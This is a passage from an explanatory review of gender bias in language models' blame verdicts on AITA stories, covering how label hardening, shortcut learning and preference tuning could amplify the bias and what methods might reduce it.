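Two other differences could hide amplification. Sharma and colleagues left out posts that divided the forum, where gender probably matters most, so the models' gaps might have been larger on the matched posts. And the forum's gap may be overestimated because some matches were poor.

The swapped stories also include many of the kind that mostly men or mostly women tell. The matched pairs leave these out, so there is no human gap to compare with the models' gap on such stories.

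### Comparing people and models on the same posts

Sachdeva and van Nuenen had seven models judge the same posts as the forum, so different stories can't explain any difference in verdicts. Splitting both sets of verdicts by the narrator's gender would show whether each model's gender gap is larger than the forum's. They also collected 476,183 comments containing a verdict, so a researcher could compare a model with the full range of commenters as well as with the top comment.

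Such a comparison would have to account for how often each model assigns blame. GPT-3.5 blamed only the narrator in 31.3% of posts, Claude Haiku in 8.3%, and the forum in 17%. With rates this far apart, the gap in percentage points and the odds ratio could again give different answers about which is more biased.

To test directly whether a model exaggerates the gender gap in its training labels, researchers could train a classifier on some of the forum's verdicts, then compare its blame rates for men and women on the remaining posts with the forum's own. But the result might not hold for a chat assistant with different training.

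Both designs measure skew using stories as people wrote them, so a larger skew in the model could come from how it judges the conduct described rather than from gender.

### The missing experiment

Researchers need human verdicts on the gender-swapped stories to find out whether the swap changes a model's judgments more than people's. Neither Vijjini and colleagues nor Sharma and colleagues collected such verdicts.

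The experiment would be fairly simple. Each reader would judge many stories but see only one of the four gender versions of each. Readers would get the same question and the same two answer choices as the models.

It would need many verdicts, but not an impractical number. If readers blame the narrator about 20% of the time, measuring the difference between two versions to within two percentage points takes roughly 3,100 verdicts on each version, or 12,400 for all four. Sharma and colleagues paid the crowd workers who checked their rewrites 20 cents per questionnaire, which required reading a whole story and answering six questions. At that rate, the verdicts would cost about $2,500 before the platform's fees.

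Crowd workers may judge differently from AITA voters, so researchers should compare the two groups' verdicts on the unedited stories. They should also record the crowd workers' gender and politics, because people of different political views have shown opposite gender biases in at least one kind of conflict. A model could therefore exaggerate one group's bias while showing the opposite bias to another group's.

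The counter-party's gender is the most promising place to look for amplification because it had the largest effect on the models. Changing the counter-party from a man to a woman raised GPT-5 mini's rate of blame by about eight points. If the same change also raised readers' rate by eight points, the model would be reproducing a human bias without amplifying it, but if readers' rate rose by only two points, the model's bias would be four times as large as theirs.

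## Why would a model exaggerate a skew in its labels?

A model can exaggerate a skew because of how people's opinions become labels, how the model learns from those labels, or how it chooses an answer. Researchers have demonstrated most of these causes only for other tasks, such as classifying photographs. The few relevant tests on blame compare models with different kinds of post-training, and their results conflict.

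### From divided opinions to single verdicts

Majority labels can exaggerate a small gap when opinion is closely divided. If 55% of people would blame a man for an act and 45% would blame a woman for the same act, the majority label is "at fault" for the man and "not at fault" for the woman, so a 10-point gap becomes a 100-point one. A model that copied those labels perfectly would reproduce the 100-point gap, but comparing its answers with the labels would show no amplification.

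The same jump can happen when a model answers. A model that always gave its most likely answer would blame the man every time and the woman never, even if it estimated both chances of blame correctly.

Turning probabilities into verdicts widens the gap only when one gender's rate of blame is above 50% and the other's is below. If the rates are 40% and 30%, the majority verdict clears both people and the gap disappears. The effect on a whole dataset therefore depends on how many stories divide opinion almost evenly. Sharma and colleagues removed such stories by requiring 70% agreement, but a model can still be undecided about a story on which people agree.

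*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) showed that hardening affects even the best possible classifier. The paper defines amplification as the difference between how often a model predicts a label and how often that label occurs, without reference to groups. When a case contains little useful evidence, the more common label is the safest guess. In one of the paper's examples, that label applies to three-quarters of cases and the evidence is weak, so the most accurate classifier predicts it almost every time, and any correction would make the classifier less accurate.

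On AITA, the more common label is "not at fault". The table applies their formula separately to men and women, using the rates of 31% and 17% from Betti and colleagues' sample. It assumes that the classifier knows the narrator's gender and that the rest of the story is equally informative for both. The percentages in brackets show how often the story alone would reveal the right verdict if half of all narrators were at fault.

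| Evidence in the story | Men blamed | Women blamed | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forum's labels | 31% | 17% | 14 | 2.2 |
| Strong (84%) | 28% | 13% | 15 | 2.6 |
| Moderate (69%) | 19% | 4% | 15 | 5.6 |
| Weak (60%) | 5% | under 0.1% | 5 | over 90 |

As the evidence weakens, the gap in points hardly changes and then shrinks, but the odds ratio grows much larger. A model can therefore have a much higher odds ratio than its labels do just because it is unsure and always gives its best guess. DeepSeek's results in the gender-swap test fit this pattern a little, since it blamed the fewest narrators and had the highest odds ratio for conflicts between a man and a woman. Nobody has tested whether hardening is the reason.

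### Gender as a shortcut

A tag such as "28m" reveals the narrator's gender immediately, but judging fault requires understanding the whole story. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on an easy signal that merely tends to accompany the right answer.

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, tested when a model exaggerates a skew in its training data. They took small pictures of clothes, animals and other objects, divided the types of object at random into two classes, and trained networks to tell the classes apart. They also created two groups by turning some pictures into negatives. In one version, 20% of the pictures in class A and 80% in class B were negatives. Being a negative had nothing to do with the object shown, but it was a useful clue to the class. It was also easy to detect, as a network trained to spot negatives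 was right 96 to 100% of the time.

The networks amplified the skew most strongly early in training. They soon classified most typical pictures correctly but misclassified most of the exceptions, such as a negative from class A. Amplification declined as they learned more about the objects, then rose slightly near the end.

To check whether the easy clue was responsible, Hall and colleagues swapped the two tasks, so that the networks had to predict whether a picture was a negative, and the type of object defined the group. Early in training, their predictions were less skewed than the data. In another experiment, each picture blended two photographs, one showing the class and one showing the group. The networks reduced the skew when the group photograph was faint. As it became clearer than the class photograph, the skew in their predictions grew and eventually exceeded the skew in the data.

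They also varied the data and the networks.

| What varied | Effect on amplification |
|---|---|
| Skew in the data | None when the data had no skew; otherwise it generally grew with the skew until the skew was nearly complete |
| Capacity (depth, width and how tightly training restrained the network) | Lowest at a middle level, higher for both very limited and very powerful networks |
| Amount of training data, from 10% to 100% of the set | Highest at a middle level, lower for both very small and large amounts |
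| Overconfidence | Weakly related; it rose with amplification among powerful networks, but the reverse held among limited ones |

Hall and colleagues suggest that limited networks have to rely on the easy clue, while powerful ones can learn the harder clue too and use the easy one to become more confident. A network trained on very little data may not learn the skew at all, in which case it can't exaggerate it.

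A more accurate model does not necessarily amplify a skew less. Deeper and wider networks were always more accurate, but beyond a certain size they also amplified the skew more. When the researchers varied how tightly training restrained the networks, the most accurate setting was not the one that amplified the skew least.

#### Would this happen with verdicts?

A classifier trained on AITA verdicts would meet the main condition for amplification, because gender is easier to recognize than fault. But the forum's skew is much smaller than in most of these experiments. The results on capacity, for example, come from groups whose rates differed by 40 to 80 points, compared with 14 on AITA. The experiments also used only pictures sorted into two classes, and Hall and colleagues say that language models need separate study.

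If the mechanism applies to verdicts, it could make a model biased even when its labels are fair. Suppose AITA's voters responded only to conduct, and men posted about worse conduct than women did. The tag "28m" would still help predict the verdict. A model that couldn't fully assess the conduct would use the tag as a substitute and blame a man more than a woman for the same act.

Shortcuts might also help explain why the counter-party's gender affects models so much. In a story about a partner, the word "girlfriend" suggests that the narrator is a man. Betti and colleagues found that their first model made this kind of inference, guessing narrators' genders largely from words such as "wife" and "husband". However, Sharma and colleagues also found the effect outside romantic relationships. A sister's gender reveals little about the narrator's, so this shortcut can't be the whole explanation.

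### Too much weight on weak clues

A model can also exaggerate a skew by relying on many weak clues. Men's posts might contain many words that are each weakly associated with blame, such as the name of a hobby. Leino and colleagues found that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model to reduce its errors, gives such clues too much weight when training examples are scarce. These errors tend to cancel out when equal numbers of clues point to each verdict, but if most clues point to "at fault", the errors add up and the model predicts that verdict too often.

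The researchers demonstrated this with artificial data in which both classes were equally common, so the best possible classifier would not have favoured either. Each class had one reliable clue pointing to it, but the unreliable clues, 256 of them in one experiment, all pointed to the same class. After training on 100 to 1,000 examples, the models predicted that class too often. The excess grew with the number of unreliable clues and shrank with more training data. The same number of somewhat more reliable clues did not cause the problem.

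The same thing seems to happen with real data. Leino and colleagues examined a network that predicted whether people would call a face in a photograph attractive. Removing features that training had overweighted eliminated 95% of the bias in its predictions.

They did not test verdicts of blame, but weak clues would affect those verdicts differently from a gender shortcut. A model that gave too much weight to words such as the name of a hobby would show a larger skew than the forum on the original posts. But its verdicts would hardly change if the narrator were switched from a man to a woman, because those words would stay in the story. Weak clues could therefore explain why a model amplifies the forum's skew, but not the gaps that appear when only the genders change.

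### How preference tuning magnifies a majority

Developers usually tune chat assistants on people's preferences. Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty limits how far the assistant can move from the reference model, which is the model as it was before this stage.

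This procedure can turn a slight majority among the raters into near-certainty, as Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved. Let *y* be the answer "at fault" and *y′* the answer "not at fault", and let *p* be the share of raters who prefer *y*. The reward model assigns each answer a reward *r* so that:

p = exp(r(y)) ÷ [exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))]

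Tuning then looks for the probabilities π that make the following as large as possible, with each sum covering both answers:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) ÷ π_ref(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second, the KL divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the reference model, π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty for that distance.

At the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to the other brings no gain. That is true only if r(y) − β ln[π(y) ÷ π_ref(y)] has the same value for both answers. Calling that value *c* and rearranging gives:

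π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp[(r(y) − c) ÷ β]

By the first equation, exp(r(y)) equals *p* multiplied by a number that is the same for both answers. Everything that is the same for both answers drops out when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1, which leaves:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × p^(1/β)

For "not at fault", 1 − *p* replaces *p*. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that doesn't use a separate reward model, has the same solution.

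Slocum and colleagues report that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, so tuning raises the raters' preferences to between the 10th and the 100th power. Suppose 55% of raters prefer the answer that blames a man and 45% prefer the answer that blames a woman for the same act, and the reference model gives each verdict half the time. The raters' odds of blaming the man are 0.55 ÷ 0.45, or 1.22. With β at 0.1, the tuned model's odds are 1.22 to the 10th power, about 7.4, so it blames the man 88% of the time.

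| β | Man blamed | Woman blamed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% | 76 |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | almost 0% | almost 100 |

Like hardening, this widens the gap mainly when opinion is close to evenly divided. If 40% of raters preferred to blame the man and 30% preferred to blame the woman, a β of 0.1 would shrink the 10-point gap to less than 2 points. The gap also depends on the reference model. If that model blamed each person only 10% of the time, the 55% and 45% preferences would produce rates of about 45% and 1.5%, a gap of 44 points instead of 76.

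Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the tuned model virtually ignores the minority. With no penalty, a 51–49 split among raters would be enough for the model to give the majority's answer every time. The usual penalty softens this, but it pulls the model towards the reference model rather than the raters' proportions, so the mismatch would remain even if the reward model represented people's preferences perfectly. In their example, people prefer apples to oranges by 70% to 30%, but the model expresses a preference of 90% to 10%. If the reference model favoured neither fruit, this would happen at a penalty strength (β) of about 0.4, which is much stronger than developers typically use.

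#### Evidence from tuned models

Experiments support the theory, though none concerned blame. After Slocum and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO, its confidence matched its accuracy less well on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The match improved when they changed the penalty to preserve more variety in the answers. Xiao and colleagues tuned two other models with a penalty designed to reproduce the raters' proportions. Compared with standard tuning, this reduced the distance between the models' answers and the reward model's preferences by 29% for one model and 41% for the other.

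The 76-point gap is the mathematical optimum, but a real assistant may not reach it. Developers can stop tuning early, which Xiao and colleagues expect to reduce the distortion but not remove it. Raters also compare whole replies, so when they prefer one that blames a man, the reason might be that it is clearer or more practical. Without the raters' choices on stories about men and women, nobody can calculate the effect for a particular assistant.

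Magnifying the majority view helps when raters disagree out of carelessness. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in one widely used preference dataset, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this is probably random error, which a majority vote would filter out. But magnifying the majority view also exaggerates a slight, consistent lean against men.

### Models that never trained on verdict labels

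An assistant that was never trained on stories paired with verdicts has no label skew to exaggerate, because a model needs those pairs to learn a shortcut from AITA's labels or to overweight weak clues in them. Preference tuning can magnify a gender gap only if the raters or the reference model already have one. The assistant's gap must therefore originate in its pretraining text or in something that post-training added.

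Pretraining text is a plausible source of the exaggeration. It may contain AITA threads, and it surely contains many other accounts of quarrels, crimes and rescues that reflect people's greater reluctance to hurt women than men. Bolzoni and Capraro suggest that models may amplify this human intuition, but they couldn't test this because the companies keep their training data secret.

Thaler and colleagues traced a gender pattern from pretraining text to model answers, though for occupations rather than blame. They could do this because the OLMo models and their pretraining text, Dolma, are both public. In their sample of Dolma, only 28 of 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The pretrained model followed this pattern closely and mentioned women even less often than the text did.

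Post-training then shifted the skew towards women. A version tuned on example conversations represented women in more balanced proportions, and a version tuned further on preferences over-represented them in most occupations. Both sets of tuning data still mentioned men more. In the preference data, the imbalance was 12.8% in the answers marked as better and 20.4% in those marked as worse. Thaler and colleagues suggest that the model learned from this difference. If so, preference data can push a model towards women even when the better answers mention men more, and counting men and women in those answers would not predict the result. The comparison between the pretrained and tuned models isn't perfect, because the researchers gave the pretrained model unfinished sentences and the tuned ones questions.

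### Did post-training add a norm about women?

Developers may train a model to take violence against women seriously, and the model may then apply that training too widely, for example to a quarrel about dishes. Fulgu and Capraro suspect something like this. They predicted that GPT-4 would protect women more from abuse than from torture, because abuse is more central to debates about gender equality. The results fit this prediction. GPT-4 strongly rejected abusing a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse every time it answered, but its average rating for abusing a man was 4.2 on the seven-point scale. For torture, the victim's gender made little difference. If GPT-4 had simply absorbed a general human wish to protect women, one would expect a clear gap for torture as well.

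Fulgu and Capraro's other evidence comes from sentences they wrote in the style of a schoolchild. In one, the fictional writer draws a self-portrait of a boy with blonde curls, yet GPT-3.5 described the writer as a girl in nine out of ten attempts. When asked about these nine answers, it cited "diversity" as a reason for five of them. This is weak evidence, since a model's explanation of its answer may not describe what produced it. Fulgu and Capraro also didn't test a model without post-training, so they inferred the cause rather than observed it.

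Newer models fit the theory less well. Bolzoni and Capraro found that GPT-5.5 had large gaps for both abuse and torture, and that Mistral Small 4 had a significant gap only for torture. If one push for inclusion caused both biases, the models that attribute masculine sentences to girls should also have the largest gaps in favor of women. But Qwen3.6 had the largest gap for abuse and never attributed a masculine sentence to a girl, and GPT-5.5 had a five-point gap for abuse but treated masculine and feminine sentences alike. Companies tune their models differently, so post-training could still be a cause, but these results count against a single cause shared by all the models.

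#### Before and after tuning

Si and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about blame, because they compared tuned versions of Qwen3 with a version of the same size that had only been pretrained. The table shows how often each version's replies fully blamed a narrator who had behaved badly. The first four rows list the standard versions in order of size, measured in billions of parameters.

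| Version of Qwen3 | Men fully blamed, intimate | Women fully blamed, intimate | Gap, intimate | Gap, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 19.0% | 15.7% | 3.3 | 11.4 |
| 1.7B | 24.3% | 15.7% | 8.5 | 5.9 |
| 4B | 40.7% | 17.0% | 23.6 | 1.5 |
| 8B | 40.0% | 14.4% | 25.6 | −0.6 |
| 4B, pretraining only | 19.3% | 11.8% | 7.5 | 9.9 |
| 4B, tuned to answer directly | 48.9% | 23.3% | 25.6 | 12.9 |
| 4B, tuned to reason first | 71.5% | 33.1% | 38.4 | 6.7 |

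In intimate conflicts, the gender gap in blame was more than three times as large in the version tuned to answer directly as in the pretrained one. Tuning also made the model blame both men and women more often, but this doesn't account for the wider gap, since the odds ratio rose from 1.8 to 3.1. Tuning also reversed which gender drew more condemning words, from about three times as many for women to nearly three times as many for men.

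The pretrained version still assigned men full blame more often in both kinds of conflict, which suggests that part of the gap came from the pretraining text. But that text may include answers written by earlier assistants. A pretrained model also continues a text and doesn't reliably answer it, so some of its output may not have been advice, and the scoring model may not have classified that output reliably. The results also cover only one family of models from one company.

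Reasoning, like size, had opposite effects in the two kinds of conflict. The version that reasons first had a wider gap in intimate conflicts than the version that answers directly, but only about half the gap in public ones. A general tendency for larger models, or models that reason first, to be more or less biased would not produce opposite effects. Perhaps longer reasoning lets a model use more of what it has learned about boyfriends and girlfriends, and less of that knowledge applies to a story about two drivers.

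#### Does safety training reduce the gap?

Levy and colleagues were more favourable about one part of post-training, concluding that safety training can reduce the bias. They tested successive OpenAI models on marital disagreements between a man and a woman. text-davinci-002 sided with the woman about 82% of the time, text-davinci-003 about 74%, GPT-3.5 Turbo about 66% and GPT-4o about 60%. The first two models had no reported safety training, and the last two did.

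The results from the nine models from other developers don't support this. Converted in the same way, their scores average about 61% both for the four models without reported safety training and for the five with it. Llama 3 70B, which had safety training, sided with the woman about 68% of the time, more often than any of the four without it. The OpenAI models also differed in many ways besides safety training, as Levy and colleagues acknowledge, and OpenAI never said outright that text-davinci-003 lacked such training.

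Their results on model size are also unclear. The bias shrank as Llama 2 grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters, but this pattern did not hold when they used disagreements written by GPT-4.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Si and colleagues compared a tuned model with an untuned one, whereas Levy and colleagues compared models that had all been tuned in some way. Learning to give advice could widen the gap, and later safety training could narrow it again. The tasks also differed. Si and colleagues asked for free-form replies to people who had clearly behaved badly, while Levy and colleagues asked for a choice between two spouses.

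Researchers could run a better test with OLMo by giving the gender-swapped AITA stories, in the same format, to its pretrained version, the version tuned on conversations and the version tuned on preferences. If the pretrained version already showed a gap, that would point to the pretraining text, and researchers could search Dolma for the forum's threads. If the gap appeared only after preference tuning, that would point to the raters' choices or to the tuning itself magnifying the gap. Repeating the preference tuning with different values of β would help separate these two explanations, because a stronger penalty should shrink a gap that comes from magnification.

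## What reduces the gap, and should a verdict ever depend on gender?

Several methods make a model's decisions depend less on gender, but most of the evidence comes from hiring, medical triage and image labelling. Only one method seems to have a published gender-swap test on verdicts of blame. That method brought a model's verdicts closer to people's but left the gender gap in place. Facts linked to gender, such as a pregnancy or a history of violence, should affect a verdict, but a story can usually state them, so the model needn't infer them from "he" or "she".

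### Three aims that can conflict

Removing a model's gender gap can mean making it match the human labels, blame men and women at equal rates, or give the same verdict when a story's genders change. Suppose voters judged 1,000 stories by men and 1,000 by women and found 300 men and 200 women at fault, but would have excused 50 of those men if the narrators had been women. Each aim would then require the model to blame different numbers of men and women.

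| Aim | Men at fault | Women at fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the labels | 300 | 200 | 50 men get blame for conduct that voters excuse in women |
| Equal rates of blame | 200 | 200 | 50 men escape blame for conduct that voters condemn in women |
| Same verdict after a swap | 250 | 200 | A gap remains, but it comes from conduct |

Equal blame rates for men and women are hard to defend as a target for AITA. The matched posts suggest that much of the forum's gap comes from what men and women post about, so a model could equalise the rates only by judging the same conduct differently. Giving the same verdict when the genders are swapped, often called counterfactual invariance, is a better target, but it isn't enough, because a model that cleared every narrator would also meet it.

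Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, found a conflict between fairness measures. They had five models rate the urgency of emergency patients from short descriptions based on hospital records, each in a male and a female version. When DeepSeek-V3.1's rating changed with the patient's gender, the female version received the less urgent rating about twice as often as the male one. Yet the model's calibration, which compares its ratings with actual hospital admissions, differed by only 0.013 between men and women, so an auditor who checked only calibration would have passed the model.

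Researchers can check a medical prediction against hospital admissions, but they have no comparable outcome for checking a verdict about blame. They can compare a model's verdict with people's verdicts, which may contain the same bias.

### Could gender be morally relevant?

The argument for strict invariance is that the narrator asks whether they behaved badly, and their gender is not something they did. Users also can't easily protect themselves from a double standard because, as Sharma and colleagues point out, any single verdict can seem reasonable and the asymmetry appears only across many matched stories. Leniency also doesn't necessarily help the person who receives it. For example, the female truck driver whom Kimi congratulated for pretending to be too shaken to reverse got worse advice than the man did.

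The best-known objections to treating men and women identically involve pregnancy, physical threat and coercion, where doing so seems to ignore something important.

Suppose a man refuses to carry the shopping for his wife, who is eight months pregnant. Most people would judge him more harshly than a man who refuses to carry it for his healthy husband. The relevant facts are that she is tired, in pain or at risk of injury, and a husband recovering from surgery would have a similar claim to help. A model can respond to these facts and still apply one standard to men and women.

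Physical threat is a more difficult case. If a man blocks a doorway during an argument, his girlfriend may have more reason to be afraid than he would if she blocked it. The relevant facts are still the difference in size and strength, any earlier violence, and whether the person could leave. A rule based on gender would give the wrong answer when a large woman blocks a small man's way.

A single coercive act can look minor until one knows the pattern it belongs to. Taking a partner's bank card might be a clumsy attempt to save money or part of a campaign to control them. The pattern consists of things a narrator can describe, such as threats, isolation from friends and control of money, so a model can look for those instead of being more suspicious when a man takes the card. Relying on gender also risks missing men whose partners control them. In the tests by Prama and colleagues, Llama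 4 was already less likely to attribute a desire for power and control to a woman than to a man who had done the same things.

These replies work less well when the story leaves out the relevant facts. If a post doesn't mention either person's size, "he" and "she" give some information about it, so a model that ignored them could guess less accurately on average. Instead of guessing, the model could ask for the missing fact, as AITA's voters do with the code INFO. It could also assess danger separately from blame, since a possible threat may justify caution before anyone knows who was at fault.

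The best case for letting a verdict depend on gender is an act whose meaning depends on gender. Telling a female engineer that women can't do maths draws on a familiar stereotype, while telling a male engineer that men can't do maths does not. A writer could state that background in the story, for instance by adding that her colleagues had already passed her over for promotion. But it seems unreasonable to expect every such story to explain the stereotype, and identical verdicts are not obviously right here.

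Exceptions of this kind don't justify a general preference for women in quarrels about money or housework. A practical rule is to require the same verdict whenever swapping the genders preserves the relevant facts, and to decide which stories are exceptions before seeing the model's answers. Young and Matthews excluded pregnancy-related cases from their data and left another 22 of 9,368 cases out of the swap comparisons because they were sex-linked. Personal conflicts would probably need more exceptions.

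Whether to correct a bias that favours a historically disadvantaged group is also a political question. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* that Claude 2.0 favoured women and non-white people in hypothetical decisions. They did not try to settle how much of this preference developers should remove, and described their methods as a dial that companies and governments could adjust. The case for keeping such a bias is stronger for jobs and loans, which can compensate for past exclusion, than for deciding who was wrong in a quarrel between two particular people.

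### What researchers have tested

The methods serve different aims, and few of them have results for moral verdicts.

| Method | What it aims to match | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints on the totals | The gender pattern in the labels | Images |
| Training on gender-swapped text | Verdicts across a swap | Working out whom a pronoun refers to |
| Penalty for inconsistent answers | Verdicts across a swap | No results found for blame |
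| Training on all the votes | The spread of human opinion | Moral verdicts, but not their gender gap |
| Preference tuning that preserves minority views | The spread of raters' opinions | Chat, mathematics and multiple-choice questions |
| Masking gender | Verdicts across a swap | Medical triage |
| Averaging over swapped versions | Verdicts across a swap | No results found for blame |
| Instructions to ignore gender | Verdicts across a swap | Hypothetical decisions and hiring |
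| Structured deliberation | The forum's verdicts | Moral verdicts, including gender swaps |
| Removing gender inside the model | Verdicts across a swap | Hiring |

### Constraining the totals

Zhao and colleagues corrected their image models after training, by requiring each activity's gender ratio in the predictions to stay close to its ratio in the training data. For verdicts of blame, the constraint would be:

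b\* − γ ≤ (men at fault) ÷ (men at fault + women at fault) ≤ b\* + γ

Here b\* is men's share of those at fault in the labels, and γ is the permitted margin, which Zhao and colleagues set at 0.05. With 300 men and 200 women at fault in the labels, b\* is 0.60, so men's share in the model's predictions would have to stay between 0.55 and 0.65.

The method starts with the model's ordinary verdicts. If men's share of the "at fault" verdicts is above 0.65, a penalty λ rises in proportion to the excess. The score for "at fault" then falls by 0.35λ in every man's story and rises by 0.65λ in every woman's, and the model chooses each verdict again. These steps repeat until the share is within the limits or a maximum number of rounds is reached (100 in the image experiments).

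The constraints reduced average amplification from 0.042 to 0.025 in one image task and from 0.040 to 0.021 in another. Accuracy barely changed, falling from 24.14% to 24.01% in the first task. In the cooking photographs, the constraints raised men's share of the predicted cooks from 16% to 20%, still below the 33% in the training images. However, Wang and Russakovsky removed nearly all of one model's measured amplification by correcting its general tendency to answer "man", so a developer should try this simple adjustment first.

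This method could create the kind of bias it was supposed to remove if it were applied to blame. The same story would score λ lower for "at fault" if its narrator were a man. Suppose a model had a larger gender gap than the labels only because it was harsh about unpaid debts and more of the men owed money. The constraint would then make it excuse men for debts that it blamed women for.

The method also needs a large batch of cases to calculate its totals. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so its developers would have to set the penalties in advance from a sample of stories, and those penalties might not suit the stories users bring.

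### Changing the training

Developers can add gender-swapped copies of each story to the training data and give every copy the original's label. Men and women are then blamed at equal rates in the data, so a tag like "28m" no longer helps the model predict the verdict. Without these copies, the model might use gender as a shortcut and exaggerate a skew in the data.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, tested a related change to pretraining text. They took a partly trained model, found documents in its next batch of training text that mentioned certain professions, and swapped the gender of the pronouns. They then repeated that part of the training with the edited documents. The model became less biased when working out whom a pronoun referred to in sentences about those professions. But the edited documents did not fully explain the bias, which suggests it also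 had other sources.

A small piece of evidence comes from AITA. The random swaps that Betti and colleagues used in training largely stopped their model from guessing a narrator's gender from words such as "wife", although that model didn't make moral judgments.

Gender-swapped copies can't correct a biased label. If voters blamed a man for something they would have excused in a woman, the original and the swapped copy would both be labeled "at fault". The model would learn to judge men and women equally harshly for that act, which is consistent but may not be fair.

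Another option is to penalise the model during training whenever its answers differ between versions of a story:

loss = error on the label + w × (p₁ − p₂)²

Developers could add a penalty, w(p₁ − p₂)², to the loss that training tries to minimize. Here p₁ and p₂ are the model's estimated probabilities of fault for two versions of a story with the genders swapped, and w sets the weight of the penalty. If the model gave a man a 60% chance of being at fault and a woman 40%, the penalty would be 0.04w. Developers could leave out pairs in which the swap changed a relevant fact. They would need to choose w carefully, since a model can avoid the penalty entirely by giving every story the same answer.

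#### Learning from all the votes

Majority labels can exaggerate a small gender gap when opinion is closely divided. A model trained on the vote shares would learn the voters' actual gap instead.

Lourie and colleagues tested this on moral verdicts from AITA. They trained models on the majority label, on the share of votes for each verdict, and on every vote as a separate example. They also tried a method that estimates how divided opinion is likely to be. Most methods that used all the votes predicted the distribution of opinion better than training on the majority label did. Treating every vote as a separate example failed on the full stories, possibly because a few posts with thousands of votes dominated the training. They didn't report whether any of these methods changed the gap between men and women.

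Slocum and colleagues made a similar change to preference tuning. The usual method has one setting, β, that controls both how closely the tuned model follows the reference model and how strongly it favours the raters' majority view. They added a separate setting, α, so that developers can control the two effects independently. If a share *p* of raters prefer an answer *y*, the best solution becomes:

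π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α)

The usual method sets α equal to β. When both are 0.1 and the reference model favours neither verdict, small differences among raters grow. If 55% of raters blame a man and 45% blame a woman, the model would blame a man 88% of the time and a woman 12% of the time. Raising α to 0.2 would change these rates to 73% and 27%, and raising it to 1 would restore the raters' 55% and 45%.

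Slocum and colleagues got the best results from intermediate values of α, because answer quality fell when α was too high. They did not test the method on verdicts of blame. Even a perfect result would reproduce the raters' gender bias, so the method can remove amplification but not the double standard itself.

Prompts can also bring models closer to the spread of human opinion. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models with people on real moral dilemmas and found that models matched people's judgments when most people agreed, but not when opinion was divided. A prompt that encouraged models to consider a wider range of values substantially reduced the mismatch. As with training on votes, matching divided opinion more closely does not necessarily reduce the gender gap.

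### Hiding gender from the model

Masking replaces "28m" with "28", "girlfriend" with "partner" and "she" with "they" before the model reads the story. If masking makes the male and female versions identical, a model that always gives the same answer to the same text must give both the same verdict.

When Young and Matthews removed patients' names, ages and genders from their triage cases, the share of gender-swapped pairs in which Gemini 3 Flash changed its rating fell from 11.7% to 0.5%. This is about the same as the 0.4% that changed when the model rated identical text twice. The model's agreement with the hospital's own ratings fell by only about 2%.

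For DeepSeek-V3.1, masking removed the tendency to rate women as less urgent. When the researchers masked name and gender but kept age, the female version still received the less urgent rating 1.25 times as often as the male one. They suspect that age, alone or combined with the medical details, let some of the bias return. AITA narrators usually give their age and gender together, so masking might have to remove both, even though age can be relevant to blame.

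Which details need masking also depends on the model. When only the stated gender changed, and not the name, Gemini showed no preference, but DeepSeek still rated the female version less urgent 1.57 times as often as the male version. Hiding only the names would therefore leave much of DeepSeek's bias in place.

Masking gender is harder in a story about a quarrel than in a medical record. If both people become "they", the reader may lose track of who shouted at whom, so a rewrite would need labels such as "the narrator" and "the partner". Pregnancy and other relevant facts should stay in the story even if they reveal someone's gender. Hobbies and ways of speaking may also reveal it, and a model could respond to these clues even when the text has no gendered pronouns.

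### Averaging over the four versions

A developer can have the model judge a story in all four gender combinations and average the results, instead of hiding gender. In an invented example, the narrator cancels a holiday with a friend at the last minute. The model estimates the chance that the narrator is at fault and answers "at fault" if that chance exceeds 50%.

| Narrator and friend | Estimated chance of fault | Verdict on this version alone | Verdict after averaging |
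|---|---|---|---|
| Man and man | 30% | Not at fault | Not at fault |
| Man and woman | 60% | At fault | Not at fault |
| Woman and man | 26% | Not at fault | Not at fault |
| Woman and woman | 52% | At fault | Not at fault |

The average is (30 + 60 + 26 + 52) ÷ 4, or 42%. Whichever version a user submits, the system averages the same four estimates, so every user gets the same verdict. This is guaranteed only if the rewriting step produces the same set of stories from any starting version.

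Averaging can't show that "not at fault" is the right answer. Suppose a second model had the same gender differences, but every estimate was 15 points higher. Its average would be 57%, so it would label all four narrators at fault. With averaging, both models would treat the genders equally but give opposite verdicts on the holiday.

The average may not even be a good estimate of an unbiased model's judgment. If the model exaggerates the harm when the friend is a woman, the estimates with a male friend are closer to the truth. If it ignores harm to men, the estimates with a female friend are closer. We can't tell which explanation is right from the four numbers alone. The results from Sharma and colleagues show that this is a practical problem. In the posts where GPT-5 mini blamed the narrator only when the counter-party was a woman, the forum had blamed the narrator about a third of the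 time, so neither clearing every narrator nor blaming every narrator would have matched the forum's verdicts.

Averaging requires three rewrites and four judgments for every story, and it is difficult to apply to written advice, which can't be averaged like numbers. Using only men and women also leaves out non-binary narrators. Fernandes and colleagues found that most models judged claims by non-binary people even more favourably than claims by women, so a two-gender method could fail to reduce that gap.

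### Telling the model to be fair

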